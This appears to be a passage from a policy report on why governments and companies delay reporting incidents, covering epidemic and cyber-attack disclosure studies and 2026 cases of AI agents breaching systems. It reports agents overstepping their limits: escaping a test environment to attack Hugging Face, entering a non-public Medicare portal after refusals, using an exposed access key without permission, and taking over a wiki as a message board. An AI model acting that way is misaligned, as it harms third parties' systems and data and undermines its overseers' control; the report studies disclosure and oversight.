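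By this standard, some of the poor reporting in the two epidemics looks like honest uncertainty. Nobody knew what caused SARS until the spring of 2003, and China's early count of COVID-19 cases was low partly because its definition was narrow. But officials didn't need to know the cause of SARS to count the patients in Beijing's military hospitals. The commission justified the order to keep the COVID-19 genome secret by saying it wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to have four state laboratories identify it consistently. That could explain a wait of a few days, but not why the genome was still secret six days after several laboratories had decoded it, or why the official laboratories needed only one day once Zhang had published.

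For both SARS and COVID-19, the strongest evidence of concealment is that officials knew something and did not disclose it until an outsider had. Showing this requires comparing dated internal records, such as laboratory results and orders to subordinates, with what the government was saying publicly on the same day. If officials were honestly uncertain, they would have expressed doubt in those records as well as in public.

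Whether a government admits foreign experts is a weaker test of concealment. An uncertain government has good reason to invite them, as Vietnam did during SARS, but a government may also refuse them out of pride or for military secrecy. Dated records should be easier to find for AI incidents, because a developer's systems log what an agent did and when engineers looked at it. Investigators could use these logs to establish when the company knew, if it had kept them and someone could compel it to hand them over.

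## Statistical studies of what makes states and firms report

Mexico, South Africa and China differed in so many ways that their outbreaks can't show how much a penalty or an offer of help usually affects whether governments report. Researchers have tried to measure this with larger sets of outbreaks. Others have studied companies that had to decide whether to report a cyber-attack, a choice similar to the one an AI developer faces after an incident.

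### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

Two events changed what African governments could expect if they reported meningitis. After a large outbreak during the 1987 Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated in 1988. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and Saudi officials reportedly focused on people from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases therefore risked making the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. Then, after a large African epidemic in 1996, the WHO set up a group that supplied subsidized vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic was under way, which gave governments a reason to report.

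Laxminarayan and colleagues used yearly figures on the meningitis cases that 54 African countries reported to the WHO from 1966 to 2002. Their main analysis starts in 1980, when they also had figures for measles. They coded each country as 1 in years when it reported any meningitis and 0 in other years, then measured the change from one year to the next. They left out 1988 and 1996 because the two policies began partway through those years.

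They analysed these changes with a fixed-effects regression, which compares each country with its own record instead of with other countries. A country that always reports less than its neighbours, perhaps because it has few laboratories, therefore doesn't distort the result. The method can't remove influences that changed over time, such as wars or budget cuts across the continent in the early 1990s, so the researchers ran the same analysis on measles, which neither policy covered.

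| Yearly change in the share of countries reporting cases, relative to the trend before 1988 | After the Hajj requirement (1989–95) | After the vaccine supply (1997–2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 points | +6.2 points |
| Measles | −1.6 points (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Meningitis compared with measles | −3.4 points (weakly significant) | +6.6 points |

Five points is between two and three countries a year, or about 19 of the 54 over seven years. Comparing meningitis with measles reduces the estimated effect of the Hajj requirement by a third and leaves some chance that it is a coincidence, but it doesn't reduce the rise after 1996. The study is therefore better evidence that help encourages reporting than that penalties discourage it.

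Laxminarayan and colleagues also found a larger drop after 1988 in countries with a Muslim population than in the others, as one would expect if the Hajj requirement caused the drop. But the number of observations implies that there were only six other countries, too few to establish a difference.

Most of the countries that stopped reporting had few cases. Reporting fell much less in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks, and the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that countries in the belt, unlike those with a mild history, could not credibly claim to have no meningitis.

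Another possible explanation is that the Saudi requirement led more people to get vaccinated, so some countries really had no cases to report. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that vaccination should then have reduced reporting in the belt too. But their measure records only whether a country reported any cases, so it could miss a fall in cases there. If vaccination halved the number of cases everywhere, a country with four cases might drop to zero in some years, but a country with 2,000 would still count as reporting.

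The WHO's standard method of reporting meningitis, introduced at the same time, is a better explanation for the rise after 1996 than vaccination, which should have reduced outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues point out that the method should have helped most in the belt, whereas reporting rose more outside it. But most countries in the belt were already reporting, so reporting had less room to rise there.

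The analysis has 1,080 observations but only two policy changes, so anything else that affected meningitis reporting across Africa in the same years could distort the result. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind can't prove causality.

### How long outbreaks go unannounced

The meningitis study counts a country as reporting even if it reports an outbreak three months late. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) measures delays instead. For outbreaks from 1996 to 2009, the median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to its discovery and 32 days to the first public communication about it.

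Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the data by five years, to 347 outbreaks. They took the outbreaks from the WHO's public bulletins and looked up the dates in three informal reporting systems, including ProMED and GPHIN. Over the whole period, the median time was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. The second figure includes outbreaks that the local press revealed, because a public communication did not have to come from the government.

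Both teams measured progress by estimating the daily chance that an undiscovered outbreak would be discovered and that an unannounced one would be made public. In the earlier data, this chance rose by 7.3 percent a year for discovery and 6.2 percent for public communication. With the later years included, the increases were 5.5 and 2.5 percent, so progress had slowed, especially in telling the public.

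Kluberg and colleagues also compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the revised IHR took effect. The daily chance of discovery was 84 percent higher afterwards, which shortens the average delay by about 46 percent if that chance is the same every day. They overstate the effect by describing it as an 84 percent reduction in delay. The daily chance of public communication rose by 18 percent, too little to rule out no change.

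The timing doesn't support crediting the IHR with the improvement in finding outbreaks. When Kluberg and colleagues tried other years as the dividing line, the improvement was greatest for 2005, two years before the rules took effect. SARS and the spread of the internet may have mattered more. A government may wait to announce an outbreak it has found because it doesn't yet understand how serious the outbreak is.

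*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) used data on the timeliness of outbreak reporting over the same years, 1996–2014, to compare two explanations for delay: that states can't report sooner, and that they don't want to. It found evidence that unwillingness contributes to delay, and concluded that better surveillance may not be enough unless reporting also does governments less economic and political harm.

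An earlier article, *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017), argues that this unwillingness arises because other states can't credibly promise not to impose excessive restrictions once they hear of an outbreak. About a quarter of states restricted trade or travel in response to H1N1 influenza in 2009 and to Ebola in 2014.

Inability to report and unwillingness to report are hard to separate statistically because they often occur together. A poor country may have few laboratories and also depend on tourism for much of its income. A convincing test has to compare countries with similar disease surveillance but different amounts to lose from reporting. Even a good measure of surveillance may not include how long a sample takes to travel from a village clinic to the capital.

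Long delays in reporting animal diseases are ambiguous in the same way. *Analysing WAHIS Animal Health Immediate Notifications to Understand Global Reporting Trends* found delays of more than 60 days in some reports from 2005 to 2021. It lists filing errors, inattention to unexceptional diseases and a shortage of resources as possible reasons.

### Cyber-attacks that companies withheld

Like an AI developer, a company that discovers hackers in its network usually knows about the incident before anyone else and may fear lawsuits if it discloses it. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks between 2010 and 2015 on 156 companies listed on American stock exchanges. Those companies had to tell investors about attacks that materially damaged their business.

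The researchers could not observe attacks that never became public, so they looked for attacks that an outsider had exposed. They counted an attack as withheld only if the company had known about it for at least two days and had said nothing before the outsider discovered it. They could often tell how long a company had known because it later disclosed when it had learned of the attack. In 2013, for example, the retailer Target confirmed the theft of data on 40 million payment cards only after customers and card companies had revealed it. The last column of the table gives the average change in share price, after subtracting the movement of the whole market.

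| Kind of attack | Number | Change within a month of the news |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then exposed by an outsider | 47 | −3.56% |
| Exposed by an outsider; company called it immaterial | 86 | +0.95% |

The changes after disclosed attacks and after immaterial ones are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 3.56 percent fall after withheld attacks is significant, and the fall was 4.83 percent when the company had been silent for at least two weeks. The typical company in the withheld group had a market value of about $5.9 billion, so the 3.56 percent fall would have cost its shareholders about $210 million.

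Amir and colleagues conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks against them. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, which would make hidden attacks look more severe than they were. The researchers used differences between states' disclosure rules to separate the two effects, and report that their conclusion holds. Their more direct measures of severity also support it, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3. Companies put the damage at 1.8 percent of their market value for withheld attacks and 0.6 percent for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies gave a figure, and the difference could be due to chance.

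The result also depends on treating the 86 "immaterial" attacks as a separate group. Outsiders exposed all of these too. If we add them to the 47 withheld attacks, the average fall within a month is about 0.6 percent, slightly less than for disclosed attacks. Amir and colleagues have a good reason to separate them, since companies may legally stay silent about immaterial attacks and may not have known about some of them. But the study shows only that undisclosed attacks are worse when the company did not afterwards dismiss them as minor.

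Share prices did not fall, so investors mostly seem to have accepted that the dismissed attacks were minor. But they were judging the harm to the company, and an AI agent that disables a foreign hospital could cost its developer's shareholders almost nothing. A duty to disclose material losses would therefore not reliably lead the developer to report such an incident.

Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a company speaks up, using Dye's model of managers who may or may not have news:

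1. A silent company's share price falls by the chance that it is hiding an attack, as investors see it, multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack.
2. A company discloses an attack if the damage is smaller than that fall, so the worst attack it will disclose does exactly that much damage.
3. Disclosed attacks cost 0.72 percent on average. If their costs are spread evenly between zero and the worst one, the worst costs twice the average, or 1.44 percent.
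4. Hidden attacks cost 3.56 percent on average, and 1.44 divided by 3.56 is about 0.40.

A company would therefore disclose once investors think there is a 40 percent chance that it is hiding an attack. This figure is rough, partly because the 0.72 percent is so uncertain. The 40 percent measures investors' suspicion, not the chance of detection, which the researchers assume is close to zero.

A vague duty to disclose also lets managers profit from staying silent. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more likely to trade their company's shares before revealing an attack when the reporting threshold depended on their discretion than when state law clearly required them to report it.

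### How the results fit the models

The models' prediction that help encourages reporting has the best support, from the rise in meningitis reporting after 1996. But the penalty in that case was fairly small, because the Saudi authorities did not enforce their requirement strictly. The National Research Council estimates that the value of medical help is often several orders of magnitude smaller than the cost of trade sanctions. The meningitis study therefore doesn't show that an offer of help would persuade a government to report when it expects a ban on its main export.

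Penalties seem to matter, but the evidence is more mixed. Meningitis reporting fell after the Hajj requirement, and *Concealing Disease* found signs that states were unwilling to report. Lawsuits can either discourage or encourage disclosure by companies. In the models' terms, the fear of being sued over an attack is a reporting penalty, while the fear of being sued for hiding it is a concealment penalty. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary that Amir and colleagues wrote for a law blog, identifies litigation as the probable real reason companies stay silent, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Yet companies in high-tech industries, which face more lawsuits, made up 22 percent of the disclosing cases and only 9 percent of the withholding ones. This difference may also arise because high-tech companies are better at understanding an attack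 quickly.

Several findings fit the prediction that detection encourages disclosure. An average of 14 financial analysts followed companies that disclosed attacks, compared with ten for companies that withheld them. This difference largely disappears after controlling for company size, industry and governance, so the analysts may not be the cause. For outbreaks, *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* found the association stated in its title. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?* linked civil liberties to the gap between ProMED's reports and the WHO's, but did not control for communications infrastructure. Free countries may report faster because their journalists would expose a cover-up, or because doctors with internet access can email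 reports.

Kluberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between reporting delays and how democratic a country was. Delays grew as democracy declined across the first three quarters of the scale, then shortened in the least democratic quarter. Dictatorships may report disease efficiently, or the outbreaks they would have been slowest to report may never have been reported and so are missing from the data.

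### The events that nobody counted

Like the record of nuclear accidents, all these datasets leave out events that the party concerned never reported and nobody else discovered. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) quotes an epidemiologist who had investigated a cholera outbreak in a tourist town where the authorities did not want to declare it. An outbreak like that could be missing from official statistics. Such omissions distort the results of studies that use the data, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

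| Study | What is missing | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Laxminarayan and colleagues | Cases in countries that never reported any | Makes governments look less responsive to penalties |
| Chan and colleagues; Kluberg and colleagues | Outbreaks that never appeared in the WHO's bulletins | Makes delays look shorter; could distort the trend either way |
| *Concealing Disease* | Outbreaks that governments hid for good | Makes unwillingness look less important |
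| Amir and colleagues | Withheld attacks that no outsider discovered | Makes withholding look rarer, and withheld attacks probably look worse |

In the meningitis study, a country that was already hiding its cases in 1987 could not stop reporting them in 1989, so it shows no change and pulls the estimated effect of the Hajj requirement toward zero. The more serious problem with interpreting the rise in reports after 1996 is that governments that wanted vaccine had a reason to improve their testing. Some of the new reports may have come from countries that had previously failed to detect cases rather than hiding them. The study would then overstate how much the vaccine made governments more willing to disclose cases they already knew about.

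Studies of delay are probably the most exposed to selection bias, because they omit outbreaks that governments never disclose, which would have the longest delays. According to Kluberg and colleagues, the WHO generally needs national authorities' consent to verify an outbreak, so their sample consists mainly of outbreaks that governments eventually acknowledged. They also excluded laboratory accidents, which a government may be especially keen to hide.

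This can even make progress look like decline. Suppose a region has 100 outbreaks a year, announces 80 after 20 days and hides the other 20. The average recorded delay is 20 days. Journalists then start to expose the hidden outbreaks after 100 days. The world now hears about every outbreak, but the average recorded delay has risen to 36 days. This could explain some of the slow progress in public communication, though nobody knows how much.

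Worsnop's result probably understates the link between economic losses and late reporting. When a government has the most to lose, the outbreaks that become public are likely to be those it couldn't hide, and it may have announced some of them quickly because someone else was about to find out.

For companies, the 47 withheld attacks are a minimum, because they include only attacks that were exposed. These were probably worse than the attacks that stayed hidden, since outsiders are more likely to notice the theft of 40 million card numbers than the theft of 400. If the average hidden attack would have cost only 2 percent of a company's value instead of 3.56, the same calculation would imply that companies stay silent until investors see a 72 percent chance that something is wrong, instead of 40 percent.

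Researchers can sometimes estimate how many events are missing by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a regulator has reports of 60 AI incidents, security researchers have found 30 on their own, and 20 appear on both lists. The regulator's list then includes two thirds of the incidents the security researchers found. If it includes the same share of all incidents, there were about 90, of which 20 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because an incident a developer has hidden well is likely to be missing from both lists.

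## AI incidents of 2026 and the developers who knew first

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. One victim was the Australian government, which first heard of the intrusion from the developer. A minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, so outsiders can trace who knew about it, whom they told and when, sometimes to the minute.

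### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its statistics portal lets researchers look up totals and averages but not patients' records. In June, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later account. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of the portal and kept searching there.

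*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs what followed using documents that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released on 23 November. The dates in the table are in Australian time. In the United States, it was 18 June when the intrusion took place.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
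| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber-intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
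| 17 September | The agency briefs Gallagher's senior advisers |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office tells the Prime Minister's office |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

### The company's delay and the government's

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual figure for the delay. The 84 days are counted from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email, and in a single time zone the gap was 83 days. OpenAI seems not to have known about the intrusion for up to 54 of those days. It found the intrusion only because an attack on another company in July had led it to review billions of old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's security team then knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before Services Australia did.

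The government was responsible for the next nine days of delay, between the email's arrival and the Prime Minister's office being told. Gallagher admitted that her agency could have handled the mailbox better. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. A weekend then passed before the cyber-security team began checking the claim. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the case on the ninth day, shortly after someone in Gallagher's office suggested contacting it "as we will get asked when they were advised".

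Much of this looks like a coordination failure. Services Australia had good reason to want the warning, and an agreed contact point with a telephone number would have saved several days. But a government that is the victim of an incident can also have reasons to keep it quiet, at least for a while. On 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to announce the breach itself. The agency's chief information security officer said he would seek the company's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent.

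Both delays left the portal open to anyone else who found the same flaw. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the intrusion, 29 before the email and five after.

The email's wording may also have slowed the response. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes its opening, which gives notice of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". Researchers use this kind of wording to report weaknesses in other people's software. OpenAI's written policy for such reports lists security mailboxes among the company's preferred channels. The staff who sent the email may simply have followed that policy, though following it also let the company describe the agency's flaw before its own agent's conduct.

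OpenAI had better contacts available in the Australian government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to California in early September to meet the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion weeks earlier, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about it by the time of Marles's trip.

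### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated this explanation to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age reports that he conceded the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

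Four weeks of checking did not produce an accurate notice, although OpenAI had good reason to check first, since an early warning can be wrong and a company reviewing billions of runs will find many harmless oddities. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its apology 18 days later, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to the text in IT-Online. In between, officials had told their minister that there was no evidence of access to credentials and rated the incident "low impact". A two-line warning in mid-August would have been less detailed than the September email, but Services Australia could have closed the portal and examined its own logs a month earlier.

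Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI had some interest in agreeing, because the claim makes its disclosure look more voluntary. But the rest of the record supports him. The portal had refused the agent's requests several times, and nobody at Services Australia seems to have followed up on those refusals in the 12 weeks before the email.

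The chance of independent detection was therefore low, and because the intrusion was long over, OpenAI could expect little help from Australia. Under the notification model's illustrative penalties (10 for reporting and 5 for concealment), a developer that expected no help would report only if it thought the chance of detection was at least 67 percent. OpenAI reported anyway, perhaps because its staff thought it was the right thing to do, a motive the model leaves out.

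They may also have thought that the secret would not last. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cyber-security incidents involving its agents. If each had an independent 3 percent chance of publicising its notice, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95 percent. Journalists and politicians would then ask about the others, so a company that has decided to tell most of its victims gains little by leaving one out, especially a government.

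### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack, by contrast, became public before the developer had linked it to its own agents. Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI first disclosed its part on 21 July, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, published by Senator Blumenthal's office.

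OpenAI presented its work with Hugging Face as a partnership. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called this "a masterclass in branding". The National (2026) quotes her as saying that Hugging Face caught someone exploiting its security flaws and found out that it was OpenAI. Members of Congress wanted to know which company had noticed first, and asked for the logs and a full timeline in a letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). In a follow-up letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs.

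Whoever traced the agents first, Hugging Face's announcement of the attack left OpenAI to either admit its role or hope that investigators would not find it. OpenAI went public a day after identifying its agents, whereas it took at least 29 days to email Services Australia. This fits the prediction that detection encourages disclosure, but the attack on Hugging Face was also much more serious, and OpenAI treated it as a security emergency from the start.

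Hugging Face was probably also far better at noticing an intrusion. The Medicare statistics portal was an ageing system that held nothing secret, so nobody had much reason to watch it closely. AI agents looking for obscure facts may visit many similar sites, whose owners are the least likely to discover an intrusion themselves.

### Incidents that companies volunteered, and incidents that came out

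| Incident | Who made it public first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, before anyone had publicly named OpenAI |
| Claude models breach three organisations | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Reuters |
| OpenAI agents intrude into RubyGems, a store of software packages | Outsiders; OpenAI confirmed it afterwards |
| Six cases of unexpected behaviour by OpenAI models | OpenAI |
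| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | Albanese, after OpenAI had told Services Australia |

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Press coverage followed the next day, so the company appears to have volunteered the news. But Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems two weeks earlier, and every developer could expect questions about its own agents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

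The German wiki incident shows how a company's classification of an event can delay disclosure. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before Reuters reported it in early September, but kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters report carried by Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described, NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats the distinction as real. The attack on Hugging Face had security consequences for another company, while the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research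 finding. But the agents had changed somebody else's website, and by calling this research, OpenAI put it outside the procedures that would have led to a prompt notice.

OpenAI also argued that there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web points out that the company had signed the EU's code of practice, which allows five days for reporting a serious cyber-security breach, though it is debatable whether the wiki counted as one. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not give the date, so the confirmation does not establish whether OpenAI told the regulator before the journalists called.

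The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. It does not include Google among them, but this is weak evidence about Google's record, since a company that reports no incidents may not have looked for them.

Even when developers volunteer reports, they can do so months after the incident. The earliest of OpenAI's six cases happened in October 2025. In another, a model looking up earnings figures for a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published it on 16 September, 114 days later. The model that entered the Medicare portal less than four weeks after the discovery behaved in much the same way. Earlier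 publication might have led other developers and the owners of data portals to look for this behaviour.

### What a developer risks by reporting

A developer that reports an intrusion gives the victim most of the evidence for a lawsuit. It may also give the police a reason to investigate, because breaking into a computer system is a crime in Australia, as in most countries. Albanese's government sought urgent advice on whether OpenAI had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The question was still open at the October hearing. A prosecutor might struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to rely on that and tell an engineer to email the victim. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has denied that its legal team discouraged an investigation of the wiki.

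Concealment has legal risks too. If OpenAI had kept quiet and a journalist had found the internal note of 12 August, the company would have had to explain both the intrusion and its silence. Even though OpenAI did notify Australia, the anger in Canberra was largely about the delay. Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, while Marles assured the public that the damage was relatively minor.

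Investors also give a company reasons both to disclose an incident and to conceal it. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had postponed the sale, and Financial Express presents the company's new openness as preparation for it. Bad news lowers the price investors will pay, which gives the company a reason to withhold it until after the sale. But if the company hides something important when it sells shares, buyers may sue once the news comes out. The study of withheld cyber-attacks suggests that the share price may also fall further if an outsider reveals the news before the company does.

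The incidents have also brought OpenAI more attention from American politicians. In a letter of 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. He also asked when the company had told its Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. The email to Services Australia went out the same day, Californian time. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the email, which may well have gone first, but in early September OpenAI had plenty of signs that people were looking for undisclosed incidents.

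Developers also need favours from governments. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee in writing that the country would have to change its copyright laws to attract data centres and AI model training. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach has intensified scrutiny of data-centre approvals. Reporting an incident can therefore hurt a company even in a small market, if the government there controls something the company wants. For the same reason, the company has a lot to lose if that government catches it hiding an incident.

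Customers may be the developer's smallest worry in a case like this one. OpenAI could and did tell them that the agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. If the breach had been caused by a product that thousands of firms already use, those firms would have asked whether their own copies might do the same, and OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to delay disclosure.

Searching for incidents is expensive. In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 specialised processors. Each incident it finds also means sending another awkward notice. A developer that had not already suffered a scandal would therefore have a strong incentive not to search.

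### OpenAI's framework for disclosure

On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By misalignment OpenAI means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Any employee can flag a possible incident.
2. Safety and alignment teams work out what happened, what is still unknown and whether the incident affected anyone outside the company.
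3. They decide whether OpenAI should disclose it publicly.
4. They assign it to one of three tracks, which determine how soon OpenAI aims to publish.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the tracks.

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further work needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
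| Larger investigation ("slow track") | Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party | No fixed timetable |

The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. The Medicare breach would presumably have gone there too, which Tom's Hardware suggests is why it was not among the six cases OpenAI published with the framework. The framework therefore sets fixed targets for cases that mostly concern OpenAI itself but no deadline for cases with a victim.

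There is a sensible reason to publish such cases later, since criminals could have used the flaw in the portal if OpenAI had described it before Services Australia closed it. That reason doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim, and the framework would be stronger with a separate deadline for the warning. If OpenAI had had to notify victims privately within 12 business days, Services Australia would have heard by 28 August, nearly two weeks before it did. For slow-track cases, the company promises only to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible", which its lawyers and engineers may interpret quite differently.

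The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's staff decide which track a case belongs on. The first six reports left out some known cases, and OpenAI acknowledged that they did not cover the full range of severity. However, the company committed to publishing some cases before it had fixed the underlying behaviour, which is more than most software companies do.

The timetable also had an effect that OpenAI probably did not plan. The member of Gallagher's staff who worried about publicity on 18 September had read about the six- and 12-day targets in the press and wanted to know whether either applied to the Medicare breach. Gallagher's office told the Prime Minister's office the next day. A written timetable, even a company's own, gives officials a reason to stop waiting, because they no longer control when the news comes out.

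### Australia's response, and the missing American one

The US government seems to have played no part in telling Australia. According to Information Age's timeline, OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia, and the Australian Signals Directorate then contacted the company's Australian team. The timeline includes no American agency between the intrusion and 19 September. As a close ally, the United States was as likely as any government to pass on a warning promptly, but it may not have known about the breach. According to Fortune, no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents such as the takeover of the wiki.

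In this case, a private company did what a notification between states is supposed to do. Writing directly to the victims avoided one of the two decisions that can stop a warning, but it left OpenAI to choose whom to warn, when, and in what words. The Indian Express reports that the company is now working on ways to report incidents to the US government. That would help other countries only if Washington passed the reports on or OpenAI also kept writing to the victims.

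Albanese set up a taskforce under his department to review how the government handles cyber incidents that involve AI. The Signals Directorate is helping with a separate forensic investigation. Gallagher has asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, better-protected government site. The government also plans national AI standards, with legislation in 2027, which may require AI companies to report when their systems break into someone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome such a duty. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, added that his company would already notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner".

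The companies risk little by offering such support while the threshold and the penalties remain undecided. They may also prefer a rule that binds their competitors over voluntary reporting, because if only some developers report their incidents, those developers look the most dangerous. A common legal duty to report, with penalties for silence, is one way to solve this collaboration problem between companies.

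Drafters of a reporting law can test their wording against the Medicare breach. If the law covered only serious harm, OpenAI could have stayed silent, because ministers called the impact low. If it covered only products on sale in Australia, it would miss an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing in the United States. A deadline that began when the company first recorded the intrusion would have started on 12 August at the latest, while one that began when it finished investigating might not have started until September. No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had the evidence in its logs but hadn't looked at it. Shortening that period would take a duty to monitor. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agent and alerted a member of staff at once.

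The public reaction softened after the apology. On 29 September, Albanese described OpenAI as very constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Other developers may conclude that they can survive admitting to an incident. They might be less confident if an agent had taken patients' records, or if the police investigate after all.

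### What a few self-reported cases can support

These cases show that an AI agent can enter a government system and leave without the owner noticing for 12 weeks. They also show that a developer can have such an intrusion on record for four weeks before it tells the victim, and that the victim's own offices can then take nine days to tell the head of government. One well-documented case is enough to show that each of these can happen.

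These incidents are not enough to show how often such incidents happen, or which developer behaves worst. OpenAI appears most often in the list partly because, after Hugging Face discovered its agents, OpenAI searched its records and journalists looked for more incidents. A developer that has never had to make such a search will have little to disclose, even if its agents behave the same way. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had looked for unauthorised access to government systems there and found none. This is more informative than silence, but Anthropic's first search for breaches had missed one of the four it eventually disclosed.

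Most of the dates also come from the companies. The Australian documents are reliable evidence of what officials did after 10 September, because officials wrote them at the time and probably did not expect to publish them. For the weeks before that, the main evidence is OpenAI's statement of when it recorded the intrusion. An engineer may have noticed something earlier, but only the company's internal messages would show it. The government's first impressions were also unreliable. Marles described the agents' use of three other Australian sites as "entirely normal" and said they had accessed only public information. Days later, OpenAI wrote that agents had used an exposed access key to query one of those sites, a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of the information they retrieved should have been accessible.

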